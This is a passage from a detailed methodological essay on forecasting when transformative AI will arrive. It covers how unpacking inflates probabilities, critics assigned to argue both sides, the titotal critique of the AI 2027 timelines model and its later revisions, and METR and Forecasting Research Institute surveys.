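Here "on course" means that AI would arrive by 2043 without any extreme events, and a "rescue" is an acceleration large enough to make it arrive by then when it otherwise wouldn't. The five factors that aren't derailments give about a 1.1% chance of being on course, and the first term, which also requires avoiding derailment, is 0.4%. If there are three possible rescues, each with an independent 5% chance, at least one happens 14% of the time, and the total rises from 0.4% to about 14.5%. Even if each rescue has only a 1% chance, the total is 3.3%.

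The second term has a large effect because it applies to almost 99% of futures. Removing all the derailments raises the estimate only to 1.1%, so leaving out the accelerations could be a far bigger mistake than including too many derailments. But 5% may be too high. If there is only a 1% chance of being on course, AI probably arrives decades after 2043 in most other futures, and few accelerations are that large. The critic who proposed this calculation conceded this, and one of the two forecasters agreed that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

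Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already account for some acceleration. Their estimate for chip and power production allows for wafer output growing by 85% a year for 15 years, so adding an investment boom as a separate source of acceleration would partly count it twice. They don't expect early AI to bring transformative AI much closer, because steam engines, electricity and computer chips all helped people make more of the same technology, yet progress still took decades. They also think that AI research is limited more by money than by a shortage of clever people, and that physical industries such as chipmaking will remain slow.

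Those arguments are reasonable, but they apply a stricter standard to accelerations than to derailments. The lack of historical precedent counts against a sudden acceleration caused by AI. A war caused by a rival's approach to transformative AI has no precedent either, yet that possibility raises their estimate of the war risk. The argument from precedent is also weaker than it was in 2023, given the 1.7-fold speed-up that led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts in November 2026.

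### How longer lists gain probability

A list can be biased even if it has both delays and accelerations, because people give more total probability to possibilities that they see spelled out. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Tversky and Koehler explain this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, compared with its alternative A, is

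P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s is the amount of support. Replacing a general description with a list of its parts usually brings more evidence to mind, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing.

Suppose "something delays AI" has a support of 3 and "nothing delays AI" has a support of 7. The forecaster will judge the chance of a delay to be 30%. If someone then lists a war, a law and an electricity shortage, with supports of 2, 1.5 and 1.5, the total support for a delay becomes 5 and the judged chance rises to 5 / 12, or 42%, even though the forecaster hasn't learned anything new about wars, laws or electricity.

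People might take a detailed list as a hint that the listed events are likely. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked participants to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's phone number. A random digit gives no such hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent the effect. One experiment tested 32 men who had planned searches for missing people. Those who first considered five ways a missing person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than those who considered possibilities inside it. This resembles asking a forecaster to list five delays and then estimate the chance that AI arrives late.

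*Support Theory* also reports that unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the original hypothesis, so spelling out the accelerations should partly counteract a long list of delays. It finds a smaller excess when people judge frequencies rather than probabilities. Asking "In how many of 100 possible futures does this happen before AI arrives?" may therefore reduce the excess, though it is unlikely to eliminate it.

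The effect varies too much for a standard correction. Support theory predicts that the probabilities of two opposite outcomes add up to 100%, but in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals above 100% in some experiments and below 100% in others. Dividing every probability by the same number would sometimes make a good answer worse.

Philip Tetlock tried unpacking with professional forecasters. His book *Expert Political Judgment* reports an almost 20-year project in which experts, typically with a doctorate and about 12 years of experience, predicted political and economic events. He found that "foxes", who combine many smaller and sometimes conflicting ideas, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

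In one exercise, held around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, some of the experts considered whether Canada would break up. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, their probabilities for the basic question added up to 1.0, as they should. Tetlock then divided the outcomes into detailed scenarios with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility. The average total rose to 1.58, and the foxes' average was 2.09.

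Probabilities for scenarios that can't happen together must add up to no more than one, so experts often finish such an exercise by adjusting them until they do. After this adjustment, the foxes' forecasts were less accurate than their original ones and no better than the hedgehogs'.

Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 100% doesn't correct the distortion if one outcome has more branches than another. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that a country will break up and an 80% chance that it won't. The expert then considers four ways for it to break up, at 12% each, and two ways for it to stay together, at 40% each. These add up to 128%. Dividing each by 1.28 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 37.5%, almost twice the original 20%.

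The exercise did little to change the hedgehogs' minds. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) similarly found that experts who were strongly committed to a theory and liked settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that historical events had nearly turned out differently. A shock list could therefore have the least effect on the forecasters who most need to consider the other side, and too much effect on those who already consider it.

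Inflated probabilities are harder to notice on a shock list than in Tetlock's exercise. Several shocks can happen before AI arrives, so their probabilities can correctly add up to more than 100%, and no total would show that the group had overestimated them.

If unpacking inflates the delay probabilities in the worked example by a factor of 1.58 and leaves the accelerations unchanged, the expected delay rises from 8.5 months to 13.4, and the net delay from 0.9 months to 5.8. The chance of avoiding every delay drops from 51% to 32%. With the foxes' factor of 2.09, the net delay is more than ten months. If the group unpacks both sides equally and inflates both by 1.58, the net delay is only 1.4 months. Equal detail therefore keeps the net delay close to its original value, but the group will still expect too many shocks.

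### Limiting the effect of a list's length

The easiest rule to apply is to require equal numbers of delays and accelerations. It makes the group keep searching once it has listed the obvious wars and laws, or the obvious breakthroughs. But six delays don't always add up to as much risk as six accelerations, and a group that needs one more acceleration may add something far-fetched. Support theory suggests that even this weak item will gain some probability simply because it is listed. It is better to require equal numbers in people's private lists and then let the group delete bad items, even if that leaves five delays and three accelerations.

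An "anything else" item on each side allows for what the group has missed. Adding a 10% chance of some other 12-month delay and a 10% chance of some other 12-month acceleration leaves the expected net effect at 0.9 months and widens the forecast slightly. If the group has named eight delays and only two accelerations, it has probably missed more accelerations, so the accelerating side's "anything else" item should be larger. People are likely to make it too small, though, because a vague description brings little evidence to mind.

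The group can also ask about delays as a whole, and accelerations as a whole, before anyone sees the list. Suppose the median answer to "What is the chance that at least one major delay happens?" is 35%. The three delays in the example give 49%. Cutting each delay's probability by a third would lower the chance of at least one to 35% and the expected delay to 5.7 months. Support theory predicts only that the two answers will differ, not which is more accurate. But Tetlock's foxes were more accurate before they unpacked their forecasts, so a group of open-minded forecasters has some reason to stay close to the first answer.

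None of these rules uses evidence about how often shocks happen, so the group also has to check how often trends like its baseline have broken in the past, in either direction. In plain months, the six shocks give a 21% chance that AI arrives at least a year later than the baseline and a 25% chance that it arrives at least a year earlier. Suppose the group finds 20 five-year periods in the history of similar technologies, and progress ended up at least a year behind the trend in two of them (10%) and at least a year ahead in three (15%). Then the group's probabilities are probably too high on both sides.

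Tetlock's results are a good reason to take this check seriously. Simple rules that extended the recent past predicted better than his experts, and more sophisticated statistical models did much better still. According to a summary of his book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, people tend to overestimate the chances of rare events, and experts do so more than well-informed non-specialists. This bias could affect lists of shocks, since most of the shocks are rare events and most of the people writing the lists are experts.

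Choosing which trends to count is difficult because people remember the ones that lasted. Moore's law is more famous than any trend that stopped after six years. Whether a trend survived a disruption can also depend on the measure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that technological progress broadly continued through the Great Depression, but American patent applications fell by more than 40% and took about 30 years to return to their earlier peak, in the 1960s.

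The record is also too short to be much of a guide to the rarest shocks. Genewein and colleagues put the growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, which is only 12 five-year periods. Even if the trend never broke in that time, a common rule due to Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a 1/14 chance, or about 7%, of a break in the next five years.

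Unlike the other remedies, a check against the past can support an unequal list. If trends had fallen a year behind in six of the 20 periods and run a year ahead in only one, the group would have good reason to expect more delay than acceleration, and a list with equal numbers on the two sides would not reflect that.

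## Assigning critics to attack a forecast from both sides

In reversal tests, imagined arrivals and shock lists, forecasters check their own work. A red team has other people check it. They should check the tails as well as the median, because a good argument that January 2032 is too early for the median may not be a reason to change the 10% chance of arrival by mid-2028.

### Three critics and a written reply

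1. The forecaster sends out the quantiles, the definition of the milestone, the main reasons and any code, then changes nothing until the critics have finished.
2. One critic argues that the dates are too late and AI will come sooner. Another argues that they are too early and AI will come later. A third checks the definitions, code and tails.
3. Each critic works alone and writes down the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles they would defend, then up to three objections. Each objection names the number it should change.
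4. The forecaster answers every objection in writing, including the ones they reject.
5. Beside each answer, the forecaster records the old and new numbers, or "none" if nothing changed.
6. The critics may respond once. The forecaster then answers the original quantile questions again.

The checker's work is mostly mechanical. They look for a case where two careful readers would disagree about whether AI had reached the milestone. If the forecast uses a model, they run it backwards to see whether it reproduces the past, try an absurd value for each input, and recalculate at least one intermediate result by hand.

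In the running example, the forecaster submits the original baseline and the three critics give these quantiles.

| Person | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | mid-2028 | January 2032 | September 2043 | 29% |
| "Sooner" critic | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2037 | 50% |
| "Later" critic | January 2030 | January 2035 | spring 2048 | 10% |
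| Checker | February 2028 | January 2032 | September 2049 | 33% |

The "later" critic puts the median three years later than the forecaster does and considers arrival before 2030 only about a third as likely, so the forecaster should ask what rules out the early cases. The checker accepts the median and objects only to the tails. A debate about the median alone would have missed both the disagreement about arrival before 2030 and the objection to the tails.

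| Objection | Critic | Answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend uses released models, but companies' internal models are four months ahead | Sooner | Accept | Every date four months earlier |
| Rapid revenue growth shows that AI already does most remote work | Sooner | Reject, because a few kinds of work could bring in most of the revenue | None |
| Hardly any test covers projects that last months | Later | Accept for the late end only | 90% quantile two years later |
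| "Any remote job" leaves out the cost | Checker | Accept, and write down the cost limit that the forecaster had assumed | None |

The revised quantiles are March 2028, September 2031 and May 2045. The forecaster shouldn't average the critics' numbers instead, because the average would depend on who happened to get each role.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Research on business decisions has compared two kinds of organised disagreement with ordinary expert advice. A devil's advocate attacks a proposed plan, while dialectical inquiry pits it against a rival plan based on opposing assumptions. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* reports an experiment in which participants developed strategies and recommendations for a company described in a case. They received an expert's analysis, a devil's advocate treatment or a dialectical one,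 either in writing or on video. The experiment also included a control group.

Earlier studies of this kind had produced mixed results. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later summarised more than 20 years of research as showing that groups perform better with either technique than with expert advice that involves no conflict. This supports appointing critics, but making a good recommendation for a company in a case study is a different task from estimating a probability accurately.

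The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that assigning someone to disagree gives the full benefit of dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. The other people's arguments were preprogrammed. Two agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. Depending on the version of the experiment, a third also agreed, sincerely argued for high compensation, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter used the same arguments. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

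The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their original view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, followed this up by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, whose real opinion was known to match the assigned position, known to contradict it, or unknown. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, judged by the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced.

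Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that you can't really debate someone who is pretending. She also says that even a mistaken dissenter can free others from the majority's influence. Sincere dissent may therefore help people think without bringing them closer to the truth.

For AI timelines, sincere critics are easy to find because published forecasts differ by decades. The "sooner" critic's own median should be earlier than the forecaster's, and the "later" critic's should be later. Asking both critics for their quantiles is a quick way to check.

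### Arguing against your own first estimate

A forecaster with no critics available can try dialectical bootstrapping, which Herzog and Hertwig proposed in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009). The forecaster makes an estimate, considers which of its assumptions might be wrong, makes a second estimate based on different assumptions, and averages the two.

Averaging two estimates helps most when one is too high and the other too low. Suppose someone guesses that an event from 1850 happened in 1820, then reconsiders and says 1860. The guesses are off by 30 and 10 years, and their average, 1840, is off by 10. But if the second guess is 1810, the average is 1815, which is five years further off than the first guess.

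According to MindBlog's *How to enhance the wisdom of one* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig tested this by asking 101 University of Basel students to date 40 historical events. The Psychologist reports that averaging made the dialectical group's answers 4.1% more accurate than their first estimates and helped 72% of the group. People who simply made two best guesses improved by 0.3%.

Unlike the experiments on devil's advocates, this is direct evidence about numerical accuracy, but the improvement is small. If a forecaster's median is four years off, reducing the error by 4.1% brings it about two months closer. The students were also estimating dates that historians already know, rather than a future date such as when AI will do every remote job.

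It is also unclear whether the special instructions caused the improvement. Some participants gave the same answer twice, so averaging couldn't change their estimate. When White and Antonakis (2013) reanalysed the data using accuracy measures that didn't depend on how often this happened, the difference between the groups disappeared. They concluded that people don't need dialectical instructions to benefit from averaging. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) stressed in their reply that a second estimate should ideally err in the opposite direction from the first.

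In the running example, the forecaster might assume that the five-year median is too late and arrive at 3.2 years. Since the baseline measures distances as ratios, the natural average is the geometric mean, √(5 × 3.2) = 4 years, or January 2031. But choosing in advance to argue only that the forecast is too late would shift the median earlier every time. To avoid this, the forecaster can make a third estimate, assuming that the median is too early. If that estimate is 7.8 years, the geometric mean of all three is very close to 5 years, so the median hardly changes.

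### The attack on the AI 2027 model

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal wrote the most detailed public criticism of an AI timeline model. It criticized the model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which was published alongside *AI 2027*. The model predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

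The simpler version of the model extends METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. The time horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes, and the model had it doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough.

Titotal mainly objected to the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take 4.05 and 3.6 months, and so on. All the doublings together take at most 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, whatever the starting horizon. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still got a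 median of 2035.

The table shows how long the time horizon would take to grow from 15 minutes to each forecaster's requirement, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. It leaves out the model's other steps, such as the time needed to make the AI cheaper and the speed-up from AI that helps with research.

| Trend | To 1.5 months (10 doublings) | To 10 years (16.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months, as in 2019–2025 | 70 months | 114 months |
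| Doubling every 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Doubling every 3.5 months, as since 2024 | 35 months | 57 months |
| Starting at 4.5 months, each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

The choice of curve matters most when the requirement is high. With Lifland's requirement of 10 years, letting the doubling times shorten cuts the time to reach it by 36 months. But the original model fixed the shortening at 10%, with no uncertainty.

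Titotal also thought the model had too many adjustable parameters for 11 data points. They fitted two three-parameter curves that matched METR's data almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

The more complicated version of the model started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In the write-up, the forecasters fitted a curve to past scores to predict when AI would match the best humans. But titotal found that the simulation never used the curve, because the forecasters had entered their own dates. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those dates.

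When titotal ran the model backwards to 2022, it gave a value of about 0.6 for AI's effect on research speed. The model expresses this effect as a multiplier, where 1 means no help, so it shouldn't fall below 1. A value of 0.6 would mean AI tools were slowing research down.

This exposed a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed (the multiplier minus 1), but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway between a multiplier of 1.1 and one of 8.5, the intended calculation gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1 = 1.87, but the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. The model therefore greatly overestimated how much AI would help on the way to a superhuman coder.

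### The group's reply

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The group fixed the bug, which made the model's median about nine months later. It also dropped one argument for doublings getting shorter and agreed that a graph it had shared publicly did not represent the model.

In its first response, the group said the criticisms weren't strong enough to move its overall median significantly. Lifland later added a note saying they plausibly were. The group fixed the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few smaller improvements of its own. With Lifland's parameters, these changes moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

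The group defended the curve. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR measures tasks by how long people take to do them. If such an AI is possible with finite computing power, the doublings must get shorter at some point. The group also argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds should lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is.

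Lifland said the chance that doublings shorten should have been higher than 45%. The group admitted that its original case for shortening had been underdeveloped, so titotal's objection led to a better argument for the same assumption. But that argument didn't settle how fast the doublings shorten, which determines the date.

### Later in December, earlier in April

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, which predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031 when every parameter was set to its median. The old model had predicted January 2027 if each doubling took less time than the last, and September 2028 if not, so the new date was 3.25 to 5 years later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down the five-year difference.

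| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | About 2 years later |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon trend | About 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Computing power needed for experiments | About 1 year later |

The two years in the top row arose because the old model didn't account for software research getting harder as it advances, and because it overestimated how much AI would help along the way. The group attributes half of the overestimate to the bug, so the bug explains less than one year of the five. The group says titotal's feedback also influenced its later modelling indirectly, but it doesn't quantify that influence, and it would be wrong to credit the whole delay to the critique.

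Lifland's forecasts are a little more informative about the cause. His median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, which AI Futures Project attributes to corrections to the model and to evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down ("downlift"). It moved to 2035 in November because of early results from the new model.

In April 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier, in an update that AI Futures Project lists with the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In December, Kokotajlo had listed developments that would move his forecast earlier, including time horizons continuing to grow at their current pace and AI revenue at least quadrupling in 2026. He also had private information that he expected to shorten his forecast. All of this is evidence about AI progress rather than a flaw that a critic found in the model.

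The shape of the curve still mattered a great deal. In December, Kokotajlo found that assuming constant doubling times instead of shrinking ones would delay the automated coder by five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 if he also used the faster recent trend. By August 2026 the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says this is because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs and people strongly disagree about the curve.

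### The critic who was missing

Most of titotal's objections, if correct, meant that the *AI 2027* dates were too early or too certain. Johnson's corrections also helped move the dates later. Titotal did include an early case among six curves that could arguably fit the data, with arrival dates for the superhuman coder ranging from 2026 to never. Titotal also said that the forecast's uncertainty range, though wide, was still far too narrow, which is a reason to lengthen both tails. But they declined to offer a model of their own, so there are no quantiles to compare with the group's.

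A critic assigned to argue that the dates were too late could have pointed to METR's data since 2024, which showed time horizons doubling every 3.5 months, faster than the 4.5 months Lifland and Jurkovic had used. Under Jurkovic's requirement, the faster trend reaches the necessary time horizon ten months sooner. The critic could also have argued that Lifland's 10-year requirement was far too strict, since Jurkovic, his co-author, required only 1.5 months.

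The more complicated model also included a one-sided term. It added up the time needed to cross a series of gaps between RE-Bench and a superhuman coder, including one for unknown difficulties. Lifland's median for that gap was 5.5 months and Jurkovic's was 3. The model didn't allow a gap to be negative, so unknown shortcuts couldn't offset the time that unknown difficulties added to the forecast.

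These objections might not have held up. The 3.5-month trend rested on few data points, and events have since run somewhat slower than the *AI 2027* scenario. But nobody knew in June 2025 that they would, and the group had good reason to hear both sides before revising the model.

Mistakes in AI forecasts can also make the dates too late. In its reply to titotal, the group said that correcting some key parameters in an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson would have moved the model's median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. Kokotajlo had also acted as the "sooner" critic when he told Ted Sanders that one of Sanders's forecasts overestimated the computing power needed to run transformative AI. Sanders had put it at 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's.

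### Rival and parallel forecasts

Thomas Kwa's criticism in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is more useful because he also published his own forecast. He objected that the AI Futures Project's December model has 33 parameters, and that changing only the one that controls how quickly doublings shorten could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

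Kwa's model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that AI can do a fraction *f* of the tasks in AI research and that people are the bottleneck on the rest, so AI speeds up the work by a factor of 1 / (1 − *f*). He put *f* between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which implies a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. The model's median date for *f* to pass 99% is late 2032.

Kwa chose several cautious assumptions, such as that AI never automates all the work. Even so, pushing the model's forecast past 2036 required both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to software research. A critic arguing for a later date therefore knows to defend those two assumptions. Kwa gives little weight to the exact date, because he spent only about 15 hours on the work and hadn't thought much about the parameter values. He also doubts that anyone can test the model against past data, since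 AI automated very little research before 2025.

Another way to get disagreement is to have a separate team forecast the same milestone before seeing a critique. Lifland and Jurkovic asked forecasters from the company FutureSearch to do this for the superhuman coder milestone. After allowances for factors outside the models, the median forecasts were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch's 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

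The teams also estimated each gap in the more complicated model separately, which shows where they disagreed. The table gives median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
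| Specialised company work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch expected AI to master long tasks sooner than Lifland or Jurkovic did. Its overall forecast was later because of the other gaps, especially the need to work without tests and clear instructions. Critics who argued only about 2030 versus 2033 would have missed this, but critics on either side could have used it to decide which evidence to look for.

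The forecasts were only partly independent. FutureSearch and Lifland used the same list of gaps and the same estimate of when AI would reach the top human level on RE-Bench, so a mistake in either would have affected both forecasts. The two teams may also have interpreted the question differently. The published forecast assumed no government slowdown, but FutureSearch later gave government intervention as one of its reasons for expecting slower progress, along with research bottlenecks and AI companies' commercial incentives. The checker in a red team should catch this kind of mismatch. A year after publication, FutureSearch wrote that many of the scenario's predictions looked close to reality and that it was updating its forecasts.

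### Signs that the exercise has failed

The written record makes most failures easy to spot. If the forecaster has accepted ten objections and every entry in the last column is "none", the critics have improved the explanation without changing the forecast. That may be right for a good forecast, but the forecaster should then be able to point to the rejected objections and say what evidence would have made them succeed.

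Another bad sign is that all the objections concern the same end of the distribution. If the "later" critic had been the only one in the running example, the 90% quantile would have moved two years later, the early end would have stayed where it was, and nobody would have noticed that the trend was four months out of date. When one critic drops out, it is better to find a replacement than to have the remaining critic argue both sides, given Nemeth's results on people who pretend to disagree.

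Critics can also be too polite. If the "sooner" critic defends a median only two months earlier than the forecaster's, the group has chosen someone who agrees with the forecast. The forecaster may also be giving in to whoever argued most forcefully if the final quantiles have moved further than the recorded objections explain. For example, the median may have moved by a year when the accepted objections account for only four months. The forecaster should then either find a reason for the other eight months or undo that part of the change.

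## How expert panels and tournaments have asked about faster AI progress

Several large forecasting projects have asked people to consider faster AI progress. Each takes an approach similar to one or two of the four methods, usually without naming them, but leaves something out.

### Two early attempts at persuasion

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute. Each team summarised the main arguments its members had raised.

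Tournament participants argued for what they believed, like sincere critics on a red team. Some teams also reversed arguments without being asked. One wrote that a war might halt AI progress, then added that the same reasoning could support faster progress because of an arms race. Another warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". But Hadshar describes no step that required every team to look for reasons on both sides or estimate how much those reasons mattered.

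Few participants changed their minds in response to the arguments. The superforecasters' final median date for a system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that by 2030 Nick Bostrom, co-author of the original reversal test, would agree that AGI existed. Three months later, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, under a different definition.

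In 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Participants were forecasting risk rather than dates, and many had probably heard the main arguments before. An exercise that produces new arguments could have a larger effect.

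### METR's question about a threefold acceleration

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on whether AI would speed up its own development. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting.

METR measured progress by effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. This measure requires deciding when two models perform equally well, which is difficult. METR told forecasters to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value. Researchers have often compared how well models predict text instead, but that comparison misses improvements from later stages of training.

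A threefold acceleration meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective computing power would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Suppose it grew 11-fold a year over those six years, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate for the past decade. To match the total growth of 11⁶, or about 1.8 million-fold, in two years, it would have to grow about 1,300-fold a year, because tripling the pace cubes the annual growth factor.

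The acceleration would also have to start earlier than the deadline suggests, because the last two-year period that could count is 2027 and 2028 together. If progress in 2027 matched the old pace, 2028 would have to bring five years' worth at that pace. Someone who expects a threefold acceleration to begin in mid-2028 should therefore answer "no".

METR then asked how the probability would change if AI reached certain research milestones by 2027. The table shows the median probabilities with no milestone assumed and with the most informative milestone assumed.

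| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

When forecasters assumed the milestone would be reached, the gap between the groups fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. Their forecasts also set an upper limit on the probability they could have given the milestone. A forecaster who gives acceleration an 18% chance if the milestone is reached and an 8% chance overall can give the milestone at most a 44% chance (8/18).

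The experts' numbers are harder to explain. Suppose an expert gave acceleration a 20.5% chance if AI reached the milestone and a 10% chance if it didn't. An overall estimate of 20% would then require the expert to be 95% sure that AI would reach it, since 0.95 × 20.5 + 0.05 × 10 ≈ 20. Either the experts were nearly certain that AI would reach the milestone, or they thought it made little difference. Individual experts may also have changed their answers in opposite directions, which the median would not show. With only eight experts, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so one person can move it.

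Another assumption was that AI would exceed human performance on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day. Both groups said this would tell them little, because many of them already expected it by 2027. By contrast, the experts thought acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

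The pilot resembles the accelerating half of a shock list. Forecasters considered a possible cause of faster progress and estimated the chance of a large effect. The published results include no matching question about a delay, such as the chance of a slowdown if a war cut off chip supplies. METR also supplied the milestones, whereas in a preparade, forecasters work out for themselves how progress became so fast.

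METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was tiny, participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and some seem to have understood the definition differently. Although the experts and superforecasters agreed about speed, they disagreed about the consequences. The experts gave a median chance of over 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year, while the superforecasters gave less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close that gap.

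### Comparing the pilot with METR's 2026 assessment

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing so far to a check on the pilot. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The two projects measured different things, so METR's factor of two is not directly comparable to the pilot's factor of three.

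| | Pilot question, 2025 | Assessment of Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Effective computing power | Improvement at well-specified tasks |
| Developers covered | Any | Anthropic |
| Comparison period | 2018 to the start of 2024 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Speed-up | At least 3 times, averaged over two years | About 2 times, as of October 2026 |

The choice of comparison period may matter most. METR's time horizons doubled about every 7 months over 2019–2025 but about every 3.5 months from 2024, so by that measure progress was already twice as fast in the later period. Doubling that pace again would make progress about four times as fast as the longer trend. But time horizons and effective computing power don't necessarily grow together, and the pilot's threshold also requires the pace to last for two years. The assessment makes a threefold acceleration look more plausible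 than it did in 2025 but doesn't settle the question.

### Three scenarios and a vote

The Forecasting Research Institute now collects most of its AI forecasts through a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The first survey described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030.

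| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI can do almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions | Rapid improvements to existing technologies | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
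| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels fit to publish after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee in some modern homes, slowly | Make coffee in any American home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

Describing fast and slow progress in equal detail is a sensible precaution, since people assign more probability to outcomes that are described in detail. In this respect the question resembles a premortem combined with a preparade. But the researchers wrote the scenarios, and panelists didn't have to explain how either future came about or what mistake had led their own forecast to miss it.

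Critics objected that even the slow scenario requires considerable progress, and that nobody could choose anything slower. But the question asked which scenario was the best match, so a world where AI stalled in 2025 would count as slow, and one where AI far surpassed people in 2028 would count as rapid. The answers therefore don't show how likely the panel thinks either extreme is.

A more serious problem, mentioned earlier, was that the institute reported forecasts of a panel vote as probabilities. Suppose one expert sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will vote "rapid", and expects no "rapid" votes otherwise. Another is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Both expect a 23% vote share, but only the first sees a real chance of the rapid scenario. In the corrected wording, the average expert expects 23% of the panel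 to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow".

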